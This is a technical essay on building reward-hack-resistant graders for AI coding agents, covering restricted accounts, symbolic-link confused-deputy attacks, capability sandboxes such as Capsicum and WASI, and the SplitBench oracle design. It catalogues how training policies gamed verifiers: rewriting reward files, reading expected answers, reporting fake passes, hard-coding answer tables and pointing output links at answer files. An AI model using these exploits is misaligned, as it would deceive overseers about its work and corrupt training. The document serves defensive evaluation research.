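- The Worker limits run time and output size but leaves processor use, memory and the network to the container's settings.

The proposal warns that a grader that relies on the submitted program's exit code will still fail open. An unprivileged program can exit with a success code too. The Worker makes it convenient to run code with fewer rights, but the author still has to write a check on what the program computed.

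*Multi-step SWE* uses a separate verifier container with an unprivileged account inside it. Its designers attacked their own verifiers during development and published six of the successful attacks, which give some idea of how much such an account can help.

| What the submission did | Result before the repair | Would a restricted account stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Left a process running that rewrote the reward file | The step passed | Yes, if the account cannot write the file |
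| Read the expected outputs by their full path | 62 of 133 cases passed | Yes, if the account cannot read them |
| Supplied its own Java test runner, which reported only passes | The step passed | No, the grader has to load its own runner first |
| Unpacked the official compiler during the build and ran that | The step passed | No, the grader has to search the files for copied code |
| Turned off deprecation warnings in a settings file | The check passed | No, the grader has to capture warnings inside the running program |
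| Stored outputs and returned them for repeated inputs | A 194-fold speed-up, against 38-fold for the reference solution | No, the grader has to vary the inputs |

A restricted account stops two of these six examples, but the examples were hand-picked, so this doesn't show how often it would work in general. In the other four, the submission never touched a file that its account wasn't allowed to use.

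The tightest restriction appears in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The study divided the energy a model used by the number of tasks it completed, so a false pass would have made the model look more efficient than it was. Submitted functions run in child processes that use Landlock and cannot create files, start processes or open TCP connections. The verifier ignores anything the submitted code reports about its own success. Where a model could have hard-coded an answer it had seen, the verifier tests the code again on new inputs.

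Before relying on the sandbox, Abkin and colleagues also tested it by trying to read answer files, escape the permitted folder, read the parent process's environment and follow symbolic links. Each attempt had to fail without exposing a marker they had planted. Such strict rules are practical because a submitted function only has to take in data and return data. A database server would need much looser rules because it has to write files and accept connections.

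### Avalon-M1's objections

The agents in Zarov and colleagues' training run share a root shell in gVisor, a sandbox that handles system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. Root cannot trace other processes or set the clock there. It has only four special privileges, which let it change file ownership, override file permissions and switch to any user or group. These are enough to rewrite almost any file, including the compiler, the system libraries and the program the platform uses to run commands. Much of the grading happens in the same sandbox.

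The developers therefore have little trust in checks that run inside the sandbox. A check that calls `find` may be calling the policy's version of `find`. Hashing the tools first is circular, because the hashing program comes from the same sandbox. Uploading a clean checker doesn't help either, because a policy with root controls the shell that runs the checker and can restore the original files while the checker runs.

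Zarov and colleagues instead keep the reference answers on a server outside the sandbox and check from there whether the sandbox has been tampered with. The server fetches a list of the toolchain's files and the graded inputs, with each file's change time, and compares it with a list made at setup. A program can set a file's modification time to any value, but the kernel takes the change time from the clock, which the policy cannot adjust.

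This is better than a hash but can still be fooled, because tools inside the sandbox produce the list. Replacing one tool would show up, but a coordinated replacement of several might not. The developers have not seen this happen in training. They also log every tool call to a location outside the sandbox, and searching that log for writes to system folders should reveal it.

They considered moving the build and grading steps to the outside server as well, which would have made tampering in the sandbox irrelevant. They rejected this because the policy's code would then have run beside the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that every session shares.

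Even when nobody has tampered with the tools, a restricted process, or jail, limits only what a program can do while it runs, not what the program contains. One environment asked for a C compiler. Its test programs were public, and the sandbox included GCC, an existing compiler, because the task needed it for assembling and linking. One agent ran GCC on all the public programs and stored the outputs in a table inside its own compiler. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch such tables, but the agent's table lookup ignored both changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the submission scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

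No account or filter would have changed that score, because a program breaks no rule by looking something up in its own table. Altering the test programs more deeply raised the table's miss rate from 0% to 98.6%. The developers consider generating new test programs for every build to be the complete fix.

When a task requires software written from scratch in a given language, the build checks that the submission complies. For Rust, the build bans unsafe code, rejects binaries that import functions for starting other programs, and limits which libraries and packages the code may use. The build runs offline, with a pinned compiler and no inherited environment variables.

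The developers also had a jail that never worked. Their first case of cheating on these from-scratch tasks was a "Rust" version of the Redis database that started a server written in Python. The grader was supposed to run it inside bubblewrap, a tool for building small sandboxes, but bubblewrap failed when root ran it under gVisor. The grader then silently ran the program as root with access to the whole file system, which still contained a Python interpreter after the clean-up. In another case, the jail covered the submitted compiler but not the programs it produced, which called GCC. The developers would have found both gaps if the grader had run a small program that attempts something forbidden and checked that the attempt failed.

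### When the restriction itself fails

Zarov and colleagues chose to grade a submission even when the jail fails to start, and they record the failure in the result's metadata. An error in their system ends the session without a grade, so if a failed jail caused an error, a policy that expected a bad grade could avoid the grade by breaking the jail on purpose.

The problem comes from treating an error as no result, not from failing closed. If an error scores zero, the policy gains nothing by causing one. But when broken infrastructure causes the error, the zero enters training as if the work had been bad. Zarov and colleagues warn that such zeros are correlated with behaviour and so bias what the model learns.

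In a fresh verifier, the harness can separate the two cases by testing the jail with a harmless program before it runs anything from the submission. If that test fails, the cause is almost certainly the infrastructure, and the harness can retry. A failure after the submission has started should score zero. In Avalon-M1's sandbox, this test would do little to separate the cases, because the policy has had root there all along.

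### Restriction as a second layer

The objection about replaced tools is decisive against a grader that shares a container with a policy that had root. It is much weaker against a verifier built from a clean image, because the harness author supplies the tools and the submission can't replace them unless some part of it runs with privileges.

The objection about content holds everywhere, but it is a reason to add other checks, not to drop the restriction, because the two kinds of check cover different exploits. A restricted account can stop a waiting process from rewriting the reward file, which a scan for copied code would miss, but it can't detect a table of answers. Zarov and colleagues keep their runtime jails as defence in depth. OCaml has no compiler flag that bans unsafe code, so for OCaml tasks they check the build files and ban unsafe modules in the source, but still run the finished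 program in a jail as an unprivileged user.

The extra restrictions also block honest work. In the Avalon-M1 run, 23 environments needed repairs for a group of faults that included blocked honest builds and results hidden by the grader or an output limit. The developers now repeat the toolchain comparison before letting it block anything. I think a restricted account is still worthwhile for almost any grader that runs submitted programs, because starting a process under another account takes little effort.

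### A link in the output directory

Suppose a task asks for a report at `/app/out/report.txt`, and the grader follows every step of the procedure. The expected report is in `/tests/expected.txt`, which only root can read. The submission runs as a restricted user that owns only the output folder.

The submission creates a symbolic link, a special file that contains only the path of another file, instead of writing a report. It names the link `report.txt` and points it to `/tests/expected.txt`, which requires no permission on that file. The grader then kills the submission's processes and opens `report.txt` as root. The kernel follows the link and returns the expected report, because root may read the target. The grader compares the expected report with itself and records a pass.

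The permissions were correct, the kernel enforced them, and the submission never read the answers. The trusted grader used its own authority on a file that the submission had chosen but could not have opened itself, so this is a confused deputy in the strict sense. The grader may also write to the output folder, for example to save a tidied copy of the report. If the name of that copy is predictable, the submission can create a link with the same name, and the grader, running as root, will overwrite whatever the link points to. Tymshare lost its billing records in the same way, except that the user typed the file's name instead of creating a link to it.

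A separate verifier may not help. If the handoff preserves links instead of copying the files they point to, `report.txt` will point to the same path in the new container, where the answers are stored. Houlamy and colleagues tell the reviewers of their converted tasks to look for links that lead out of the folders a submission may change. When Abkin and colleagues tested links, the restricted process followed them, so the kernel applied that process's limits. The danger arises when the grader follows the link with its own rights.

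Checking whether the report is a link before opening it works only if nothing can replace the file in between, which is another reason to kill the submission's processes first. The check also misses the case where a folder along the path is a link. On Linux, the `openat2` call can reject any path that contains a link, or any path that leads outside a given folder. The grader should also confirm that the report is an ordinary file of reasonable size, because opening certain special files can leave it waiting forever.

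Alternatively, the grader can give up its privileges before it reads the report. A child process switches to the restricted account, opens the file and passes the contents back. Opening the link to the expected answers then produces a permission error, which counts as a failure. This resembles the first repair at Tymshare, a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was using. It has a similar weakness, since the grader's author has to remember the switch wherever the grader opens a file that the submission could have named, including in log collectors, clean-up scripts and third-party libraries. If the switch is missing in even one place, the grader opens that file as root and the kernel allows it.

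## Granting submitted code only explicit capabilities

The symbolic link to the expected answers worked because the submission chose the file and the grader's account supplied the permission to open it. In a capability system, a reference to an object inseparably combines its identity with the permission to use it, so the grader's author doesn't have to remember to drop privileges before each risky open. A program can use an object only through such a reference, and anyone who wants the program to use the object has to hand one over. A submission that holds no reference to the expected answers cannot direct the grader to them.

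### One reference for the name and the permission

At Tymshare, one mechanism specified which file the compiler should write to, and another determined whether it had permission. Hardy recalls that the rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen boolean operators. Each clause that allowed something new created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. A capability removes the need for such a rule because it both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it.

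Miller and colleagues use "no designation without authority" to mean that designating a resource always carries permission to use it. They argue that this property rules out ambient authority, because a program must designate a resource to use it and, in doing so, also chooses the permission. Unforgeable permissions give weaker protection when they are separate from the resources they apply to. A program that is told which resource to use, and tries every permission it holds, can still become a confused deputy.

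The usual alternative is an access control list, or ACL, which records which accounts may use each resource. Unix file permissions are a simple version. In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Tyler Close argues that access decisions based on ACLs cannot be correct once more than two parties interact, because the system loses the necessary information when one party passes a message to another.

On a W3C mailing list, Close (2009) gave the example of a photo site and a printing site that keep their files with the same storage site. To print a photo, the photo site asks the printing site for an address and tells the storage site to copy the photo there. A malicious printing site replies with the address of one of the photo site's other photos. The storage site overwrites that photo because the request comes from the photo site, which has permission to write there. A grader that opens a path it got from the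 submission is in the photo site's position, with the kernel acting as the storage site.

Ian Hickson, another participant, objected that the photo site had trusted hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made, since both addresses have the same form and belong to the storage site that everyone is supposed to use. Close proposed putting an unguessable secret in each address, so that anyone who knows an address may use it. The printing site could then reply only with addresses it knew, and the message format would not change.

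Hickson's objection is stronger in grading, where the grader's author often knows in advance which few paths are acceptable. But a path check must also withstand the link tricks described earlier. Passing a reference avoids them because the grader never looks up a name that the submission supplied.

Secrets are poor capabilities for a grader, though they work well on the web. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* describes the common defence against forged web requests, in which a site hides an unguessable value in its own forms and rejects any request without it. A grader could likewise require a random token beside each test result, but a submission running in the process that holds the token can read it from memory and print it. A file descriptor is safer because the kernel keeps the real reference. The descriptor's number means nothing outside the process that holds it, so printing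 the number doesn't pass on the reference.

Stachowiak (2009), writing from Apple, did not accept the general argument. He told Miller that the literature mostly addressed whether capability systems have technical flaws and can do what ACLs do, which did not settle how to design secure systems. Similarly, showing that a submission cannot reach the reward file in a grader does not show how many useful tasks an author can grade that way.

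### File descriptors and Capsicum

Passing a file descriptor to a child process adds to the access it already has. The child can still open every path that its account may open, so the builder also has to remove the child's ability to open resources by name.

Watson, Anderson and colleagues added that step to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, in *Capsicum* (2010). A process calls `cap_enter` and from then on can use only what it already holds or receives through a channel it holds. It cannot open a file by its path, signal another process by its process ID or connect to a network address. The restriction passes to all its descendants, and FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)* manual page confirms that no process can lift it.

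A process with a descriptor for a folder can still open files beneath that folder. For example, a descriptor for `/lib` lets it open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`. The original design refuses any path containing `..`, even one that stays inside the folder, because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise escape by rearranging the folders during a lookup.

A process with an ordinary read-only file descriptor can still try to change the file's permissions. Capsicum attaches a mask of about 60 possible rights to the descriptor, and a process that makes a new capability from an existing one can only remove rights. A harness builder can therefore let submitted code read a file and do nothing else to it.

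A program opens everything it needs with its ordinary authority, restricts the rights on the resulting descriptors, and then enters capability mode. Watson and colleagues converted tcpdump, which displays network traffic, by adding two lines. The converted program could not look up host names, because a library opened its settings file only at the first lookup, after tcpdump had entered capability mode. Python also loads many modules only when a program asks for them, so a grader's child process has to load every permitted module before it enters capability mode, or honest submissions will fail.

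Most grading containers run Linux, which doesn't include Capsicum. An author can approximate it by passing the descriptors and then installing a seccomp filter that blocks every call that opens files, makes connections or starts programs. The filter can't check paths, but this doesn't matter if the submission needs none. If some folders must stay accessible, Landlock works better.

### WebAssembly and WASI

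WebAssembly is a portable program format. A WebAssembly program can access only its own memory and affect the outside world only by calling functions that the host provides. WASI is a standard set of these functions for resources such as files, clocks and networks. According to WASI's *Security*, a program starts with no outside access and gets only what the host grants.

How WASI grants access depends on the version. In P1, the first version, the host opens folders in advance and passes their descriptors to the program at start-up. Under WASI's design principles, a program can get a handle only by receiving it or by deriving it from one it already has. The program can therefore open a file inside a granted folder, but it cannot open `/tests/expected.txt` by path alone.

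In P2, the compiled program lists each kind of access it needs as a separate import. A grading harness can therefore check the list before running anything and reject a sorting function that imports network access. P3 makes network access implicit once the host has granted it, so the program no longer passes a network handle with each call. Network access is then close to ambient again inside a program with that grant, but a grader that withholds the network import is unaffected.

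The WASI documentation describes this as stronger than typical process isolation because the limits hold regardless of what the host process is allowed to do. That is true as long as the runtime, which executes the WebAssembly, works correctly. A runtime bug could give the submission all the authority of the host process, so it is sensible to run the runtime under a restricted account as well.

### Hardened JavaScript

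Hardened JavaScript isolates untrusted code within a single process. SES, the package that provides it, runs the code in compartments, each with its own global variables. A compartment gets no functions from the host unless the host adds them. All compartments share the language's built-in objects, such as the methods for sorting arrays, and calling `lockdown` freezes these objects so that no code can alter them.

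Freezing would block one kind of exploit described earlier, in which a submission replaced a comparison function that the grader also used. The grader's own objects need freezing too, and Endo, the project behind SES, provides a `harden` function for this. Compartments also have no clock or source of randomness by default. Agoric documents how a host can supply a random-number generator with a fixed seed, which a grader could use to make runs repeatable.

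The protection applies only to code that runs in a compartment. According to Hardened JavaScript's documentation, `lockdown` leaves powerful objects in the original global scope, so a harness that loads the submission there gives it access to all of them. Compartments also share a thread with the code that calls them, so an endless loop in the submission would stall the grader.

The boundary can also fail. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32792* describes a flaw in SES before version 1.12.0 that let confined code read certain variables from the scripts of the surrounding web page. A grader running in a browser could have exposed its answers this way, but one running on a server would not have, because the flaw affected only web pages and browser extensions. Since so much depends on one library, a separate process is a worthwhile second boundary.

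### Why Python needs an outside boundary

Ordinary Python cannot support compartments, because giving a submission almost any object as a capability may also give it access to the rest of the program. A function carries a reference to the global variables of the module that defined it. An exception carries a record of the functions that were running, which code can use to reach its callers' variables. o3 found a benchmark's reference answer in roughly this way.

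In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) describes three years of trying to close these paths. The project began after participants in a public challenge quickly broke another developer's sandbox, which hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code. Stinner added more protections and released pysandbox in June 2010, and someone escaped it within about three months. After each escape, Stinner blocked another part of the language.

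A security challenge in 2013 turned up two more sandbox escapes in less than a day. One used the `compile` function, which quotes the faulty line when it reports a syntax error, to read arbitrary files line by line. The other used a traceback to reach a trusted caller's variables. Stinner concluded that the design could not work, because its security depended on the whole Python core, more than 126,000 lines of C. By then the sandbox also blocked basic operations such as deleting a dictionary entry, which made it useless for most real programs.

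Shared modules are a separate problem. Ribbens (2016), in *Challenge*, tried another restricted mode that banned every name starting with an underscore, but still regarded imports as fundamentally unsafe because untrusted code could alter a module that the surrounding application would then use. NetArena's submission did this to a graph library. Running the submission in a subinterpreter, a second Python interpreter within the same process, doesn't help either. A contributor to *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* points out that each subinterpreter contains the full Python runtime and is just as hard to confine.

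Stinner advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. Fijalkowski (2016), who had tried to talk Stinner out of pysandbox at the start, agreed in *Challenge*. The boundary for a Python submission therefore has to be a process or a WebAssembly instance that contains the entire interpreter.

PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, once offered a version built on this principle. The untrusted program ran in a child process whose only system calls were to read from one pipe and write to another. To open a file, it wrote a request to the output pipe and waited for a reply. A trusted controller chose the reply and could present an entirely made-up file system. The documented version is now unmaintained, but the design suits a grader well because the child can communicate only through a stream of bytes that the grader inspects.

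### A grader for a sorting function

Suppose a task asks for a Python function that sorts a list of integers, and the only file in the handoff is `solution.py`. The grader runs as a parent process in a fresh verifier, and the submission runs in a child process that receives three handles:

| Handle | Rights | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Read | The contents of `solution.py` |
| Input pipe | Read | The lists to sort |
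| Output pipe | Write | The parent, which accepts a limited number of bytes |

The parent grades in this order:

1. It opens `solution.py`, refusing links, and checks that it is an ordinary file of reasonable size.
2. It creates the two pipes and starts a clean Python interpreter as the child, with an empty environment and no other open descriptors. Standard error is closed too, since it would otherwise be a second output channel.
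3. Trusted start-up code in the child loads the permitted modules, sets limits on memory and new processes, enters capability mode, and only then runs the submitted source.
4. The parent generates a random list, keeps a copy, and sends the list through the input pipe as JSON, a plain data format.
5. It reads the reply, also as JSON. If the reply is too long or too late, the parent kills the child and records a failure.
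6. It checks the reply against its own copy of the list, and repeats the last three steps for each further list.

The check can be very short:

```python
def passes(sent, reply):
    return (
        type(reply) is list
        and all(type(x) is int for x in reply)
        and reply == sorted(sent)
    )
```

The parent tests each element because Python treats `True` and `1.0` as equal to 1. If parsing or checking raises an error, the parent counts it as a failure. The parent never imports `solution.py`, so the `sorted` it calls is Python's built-in.

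Once in capability mode, the child has no way to name:

- the reward file, the tests, or any other file by its path;
- programs such as `python3` or `curl`, which it might otherwise replace;
- the parent process, which it might otherwise signal or inspect;
- network addresses and local services, including the Docker socket;
- named shared memory belonging to other programs.

The child cannot acquire these things later either. Miller and colleagues point out that passing a capability never connects two objects that had no existing path between them. This guarantee depends on keeping data transfer separate from capability transfer, so this design uses pipes, which carry only bytes, instead of Unix sockets, which can also carry file descriptors.

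A restricted account can block most of the same things if every file has the right permissions and no service accepts requests from untrusted processes. In the SkillsBench task on Civilization VI, an unprivileged policy got around file permissions through a sandbox control program that required no password. A process in capability mode could not have connected to that program unless somebody had given it the connection, even if the task's author didn't know the program existed.

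Two submissions that run under the same account can also interfere with each other's files and processes. In capability mode, each process has its own set of handles, so the grader can run many submissions at once without creating an account for each.

### Trying the three mistakes

Here is how the sorting grader fares against the three mistakes behind the earlier exploits:

| Mistake | Stopped? | Which part of the design stops it |
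|---|---|---|
| Following a name the policy controls | Yes, after the first step | The child returns numbers, never a path |
| Running policy code in the grader's process | Yes | The process boundary, and a reply format that cannot contain code |
| Accepting a report the policy could write | Only in part | The child has no handle to the reward file, but the parent has to check what arrives through the pipe |

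Opening files by name in the first step still carries some risk, because the submission may have made `solution.py` a link and the parent still has its ordinary authority. Splitting the parent in two can reduce this risk. A small program opens the source, the pipes and the reward file, then passes the handles to a checker that enters capability mode before it reads anything from the submission. If a bug makes the checker treat submitted text as a path, the kernel will refuse to open it.

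The process boundary keeps policy code out of the grader's process, as any separate process would. The three exploits from the Meta and Duke study fail here for much the same reasons they fail under its strict evaluator.

Restricting capabilities prevents only some false reports. FrontierSWE's policy wrote its score directly into the reward file, which a child process without a handle to that file cannot do. But if the tests ran in the child and it sent back "pass" or "fail", the submission could send "pass" through a pipe it was allowed to use. The sorting grader avoids this because the child returns a sorted list, which the parent can check.

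### A proof that capabilities are not enough

Rajani, Garg and Rezk describe the general form of that weakness in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They define a small programming language in which an attacker's code runs alongside trusted code, and ask when the trusted code can become a confused deputy.

Take something the attacker wants to overwrite, and call it *r*. Let *F*(*c*) be the final value of *r* when the whole program runs with attacker code *c* in it. Let *D*(*c*) be the final value when *c* runs alone, from the same starting point and with only the attacker's own authority. The program is free of confused deputy attacks on *r* if, for every *c* with which it finishes, at least one of these holds:

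- *F*(*c*) = *F*(*c*′) for every other attacker code *c*′ with which the program finishes, so the attacker has no influence over the result.
- *F*(*c*) = *D*(*c*″) for some attacker code *c*″, so the attacker could have written that value without help.

One of their examples needs only small changes to become a grader. The attacker can write to a flag but not to the reward, which starts at 0. The trusted code sets the reward to 1 if the flag is true and to 0 otherwise. The attacker can therefore get a reward of 1 by setting the flag to true, but could not have changed the reward without the trusted code. This makes it a confused deputy attack, even though the attacker never passed a reference to the trusted code.

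Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference, as with Hardy's compiler. They don't stop attacks in which the trusted code already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. Rajani and colleagues give several examples, each with a counterpart in grading:

| Their example | A grader with the same fault | Do capabilities stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses the file the compiler writes | A submitted setting names the log file | Yes |
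| Trusted code copies the attacker's value into a protected place | The grader copies a reported score into the reward file | No |
| Trusted code acts on the attacker's flag | The grader records a pass when the submission reports one | No |
| A place the attacker owns already holds a protected reference, and trusted code writes through it | The grader leaves a handle to the reward file in a table of outputs that the submission fills | No |

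Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities prevent the common kind of confusion, where a malicious party names a resource it should not reach, so this doesn't contradict them. By Karp's criterion, the flag example is not a confused deputy, because the attacker never names anything, but a grader with that fault still gives false passes.

Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a reference to a protected object that the attacker cannot write directly. Nothing can then write to the protected objects, so the attacker cannot get trusted code to do it. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions make their language useless for almost any practical purpose.

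The definition allows one exception, called endorsement. The compiler has to write a bill whose amount depends on the user's source code, so the user inevitably has some influence over the billing file. The programmer marks the code that calculates the bill as endorsed, meaning that it acts on the user's input deliberately, and the definition then excludes that code.

Every useful grader needs this exception, because a reward that the submission could not influence would be worthless. In the sorting grader, the endorsed code is the checker, including the line that writes the reward. Restrictions too limiting for a general-purpose language are realistic here, since only one file needs protection and only one program needs to write it. The grader's author can keep the handle to the reward file away from all other code. But the theorem does not cover the checker, where a mistake matters most.

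As an alternative, Rajani and colleagues propose tracking where each value came from. The system labels every value with the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write low-labeled values to protected places. The full version, which also tracks influence through decisions such as the flag, prevents every attack without needing the two restrictions. But it would also refuse to write any reward that depended on the submission unless the harness author endorsed the check, so the harness author would still have to get the check right.

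### Grants that are too broad

Capabilities protect only what the builder withholds, and a grant chosen for convenience can include too much. A grader might give a WebAssembly program read-only access to `/app/` because the submission's helper files are there. In Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, that permission covers every file beneath the folder. If `/app/tests/` contains the expected answers, the permission also lets the submission read them.

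In December 2009, Close warned against permissions such as permission to delete anything a request names, and recommended permission to delete one specific resource instead. For a grader, this means granting a submission access to each file it needs individually, or copying those files into an otherwise empty folder and granting access to that folder.

Developers sometimes grant capabilities by accident. Watson and colleagues examined FreeBSD's program for obtaining network addresses, which its developers had already split into privileged and unprivileged parts. The unprivileged part still held a raw network socket, a handle to the address database and a channel for writing arbitrary log messages. A harness author can find such accidental grants by listing the child's open descriptors just before the submitted code starts. FreeBSD's `procstat` shows them with their rights, and Linux lists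 them in `/proc` under the child's process ID.

### Harmful content in permitted files

A capability controls access to a file or a pipe but not what the bytes in it mean. Capability mode would not have stopped the Lean submission that switched off the proof check, because the submission made that change in a source file it was supposed to edit. It also would not have stopped the compiler with a table of stored outputs, which needed no access to anything outside itself.

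The sorting grader is exposed in the same way in two places. The source file could contain stored answers, but testing on random lists makes these useless. The reply could also attack the parser, for example with thousands of nested brackets or a number with millions of digits. The byte limit helps, but the parser also needs limits on nesting depth and number size.

### Builds need more than a few handles

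A sorting function can run with three handles, but compiling a large program requires far more. A build starts many other programs by name, reads header files from across the system and writes temporary files. Watson and colleagues found that even starting a program relies on global names. A program file normally contains the path of the linker that loads it, so they had to write a special loader for capability mode.

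A build that is granted every capability it requests is hardly more confined than one run under a restricted account. Building in a throwaway container, with no network and nothing worth stealing, and taking out only the finished program is more practical. The grader then runs that program with a few explicit handles. WebAssembly suits this arrangement because the finished program can be a single file. The harness can also inspect a P2 program's imports before running it. A careful build does not make the program trustworthy, because the policy still wrote its code.

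Libraries such as Astropy are awkward for a different reason, which is that their tests create objects, call methods on them and pass them back to the library. These steps are harder to send through a pipe than a list of integers. Whoever writes the grader has to turn each step into a message and decide what to do with objects that cannot be copied. Stinner had this problem when moving pysandbox to a separate process, because every object that crossed the boundary had to be converted to plain data first.

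### Costs and evidence

In published measurements, Capsicum required little extra code and run time, though the measurements come from ordinary software. Watson and colleagues put the compression routines of gzip in a sandbox that received one input handle and one output handle, much like the sorting function. This added 409 lines of code, about 16% of the program, and made each run 2.4 milliseconds slower regardless of file size. The Chromium browser needed only about 100 lines, but its developers had already divided it into separate processes.

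The researchers also introduced a bug when they converted gzip. They forgot to pass the compression level into the sandbox, which at first made the sandboxed version seem faster than the original. The compiler gave no warning because the variable existed both inside and outside the sandbox. If whoever writes a grader forgets to pass in a setting, the grader could likewise fail honest submissions without any warning.

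There is less evidence about exploits. Zeng and colleagues attacked repaired graders, and Zheng and colleagues compared six isolation mechanisms, but neither study covered a grader built on Capsicum, WASI or Hardened JavaScript. The case for these designs therefore rests on their structure and on evidence from related systems. The nearest example in grading is an energy study in which Abkin and colleagues confined submitted functions with Landlock and still needed independent checks on what the functions returned.

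## Moving the expected answers and the verdict out of the test environment

The sorting grader holds up because the submitted function only returns a list, which is checked in a process where the function never runs. SplitBench, by Houlamy and colleagues, applies the same separation to whole benchmarks. Its designers assume that the submission completely controls the environment where the tests run. A separate trusted program, the oracle, holds the expected answers and decides the verdict without running any submitted code.

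Only the hidden data and the random seed that the operator chooses for each run have to stay secret. The hidden data consists of the expected answers and any unreleased test inputs. The grading code can be public.

### The slicing task, step by step

In the ABS task, the original test puts the input `"abcdef"[::2]`, the expected value "ace" and the comparison in one program with the policy's interpreter. SplitBench pulls them apart:

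1. When the policy finishes, SplitBench stops its environment and compares every file in the interpreter's repository with the original image. It lists each changed file with a digest of its contents. The list leaves out Go test files and the build cache, so the policy's changes to those stay behind.
2. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original image and builds the interpreter once.
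3. The oracle releases a list of inputs, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected values.
4. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each input and returns the type and value of each result. It holds no answers and compares nothing.
5. SplitBench checks the format of this reply, called the observation, and the oracle compares each value with the expected one.

The oracle applies the original Go test's rules to the types and values that come back. The full conversion takes about 300 lines of code for the adapter and 259 for the oracle.

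The policy's files could compromise the container that reads them in the first step. That container therefore has no network access and runs nothing from the workspace, and SplitBench checks its output against limits on location, number and size. Taking over the container gains the policy nothing, because any list that passes the checks describes files the policy could have written anyway. The replaced `curl` from Terminal-Bench lies outside the folders that SplitBench captures, so it doesn't reach this stage.

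The observation must be a single JSON value in a strict format, with a bound on every field. It doesn't include a label for the test it answers. SplitBench adds that label itself, since it started the container and reads the observation directly from it, so a submission can't pass off one test's result as another's. SplitBench fails closed when something goes wrong inside the container. If the container software itself breaks, the attempt gets no verdict, which never counts as a pass.

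Whoever converts a task writes the oracle as two functions. The first, `plan`, reads the hidden data and the seed, then pairs each set of inputs with its expected answers, which stay on the host. The second, `judge`, compares the replies from the test environment with those answers. `judge` always gives the same result for the same evidence, and SplitBench stores that evidence, so anyone with the files can recompute a verdict later. The oracle runs on the host in its own process, with limits on time and memory in case a reply makes `judge` hang.

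Some tasks can be graded without running any policy-written code. In Terminal-Bench's chess-best-move, the policy looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. SplitBench reads that file up to a size limit, and the oracle compares the moves with the expected ones.

### What a forger has to guess

The adapter runs in the same environment as the submission, so a submission can replace it and send arbitrary observations. Reporting that every test passed doesn't help, because the oracle checks only values. A forged observation must contain the right values for inputs that the submission first sees during grading.

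Suppose the oracle checks *n* values, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the submission's best guess at the *i*-th value is right, given everything it knows. If the values are independent, a forged observation passes with probability

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

For ten yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no, *P* is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. That is low for a single attempt, but in training about 6% of 64-attempt groups would include at least one lucky guess. If each answer is "yes" nine times out of ten, a forger who always answers "yes" passes 35% of the time. Strings such as "ace" are much harder to guess.

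If the answers are public, every *p*ᵢ equals 1 and the protection disappears. A predictable seed has the same effect, since the policy can work out the random inputs in advance and store the results. SplitBench draws inputs from the secret seed only where the original test used random ones. The ABS inputs are fixed and public, so a policy that has memorized DeepSWE's tests could return "ace" from a table.

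Feedback also gradually reveals the expected answers. SplitBench reports results only to the operator, whereas a training run feeds the reward back to the policy. A pass or fail reveals little, but if the reward is the fraction of correct answers, someone who saw it could find the answers to ten yes-or-no questions in ten attempts by changing one answer at a time. A grader used for training should therefore draw new inputs for each attempt where the task allows it.

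### A clean environment for every case

Hiding the answers is not enough. In Terminal-Bench's polyglot-c-py task, a program's Python side can replace its compiled C side between tests, so a submission whose own C side prints nothing can pass the original tests. An oracle alone would not catch this, because the C run would still return the correct value.

SplitBench runs each case in its own environment. A case is a test or a group of tests that the benchmark runs together. SplitBench does shared work such as compiling once and saves a snapshot. Each case starts from a separate copy of the snapshot, which SplitBench destroys when the case ends. The build step has no access to test inputs, so it can't prepare for them. In polyglot-c-py, the Python side now runs where it can't modify the C program whose output goes to the oracle.

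An attacker who had read the grading code could still pass the task by cheating. Its tests use three fixed inputs, and a submission with a table of the three answers passed. Inputs within one case also share an environment. The ABS conversion groups its 109 inputs into four cases, so most inputs are not isolated from the others in their case.

### How far this is a capability design

SplitBench resembles a capability design in how little access it grants. During grading, a submission receives its inputs and a way to return one bounded value, but has no access to the reward or the answers. The labelling of observations comes closest to a true capability, because the channel a reply arrives through determines which case it belongs to, and the submission cannot choose a different one.

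Submitted code has ordinary ambient authority inside its container, which is harmless only because nothing in the container decides the verdict. SplitBench enforces its boundaries conventionally, with Docker settings, a list of folders to mount and firewall rules, and one wrong mount could expose the answers. Houlamy and colleagues count such a misconfiguration as a flaw in SplitBench, but they assume that the kernel and the container software work correctly.

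While the policy is working on a task, a relay forwards its requests to the model provider and adds the account's credentials, so the policy never holds a key. This makes the relay a deputy in Hardy's sense. The provider account may also include file storage, where one run could leave notes for the next, so by default the relay forwards only requests for model output.

A proxy handles all other traffic and allows connections only to the sites that the task lists. It can't detect what the policy does on a permitted site. A capability to download one named package would be narrower than permission to visit the package server. The proxy could come closer to that narrower grant by checking individual requests, but it would then have to inspect encrypted traffic.

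### Other frameworks

Houlamy and colleagues rated seven existing arrangements against the same attacks. The table gives their ratings for two kinds of attack that only SplitBench prevents by design.

| Arrangement | How it grades | Prevents forged results? | Prevents interference between cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Scorer on the host, tests usually in the policy's sandbox | Partly, or up to the author | Partly, or up to the author |
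| SWE-bench harness | Fresh container, verdict from the test log | Partly, or up to the author | No |
| METR Task Standard | Policy's container, scorer under another user | Partly, or up to the author | No |
| SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs | Policy's machine, reused | No | No |
| Harbor, shared container | Policy's container | No | No |
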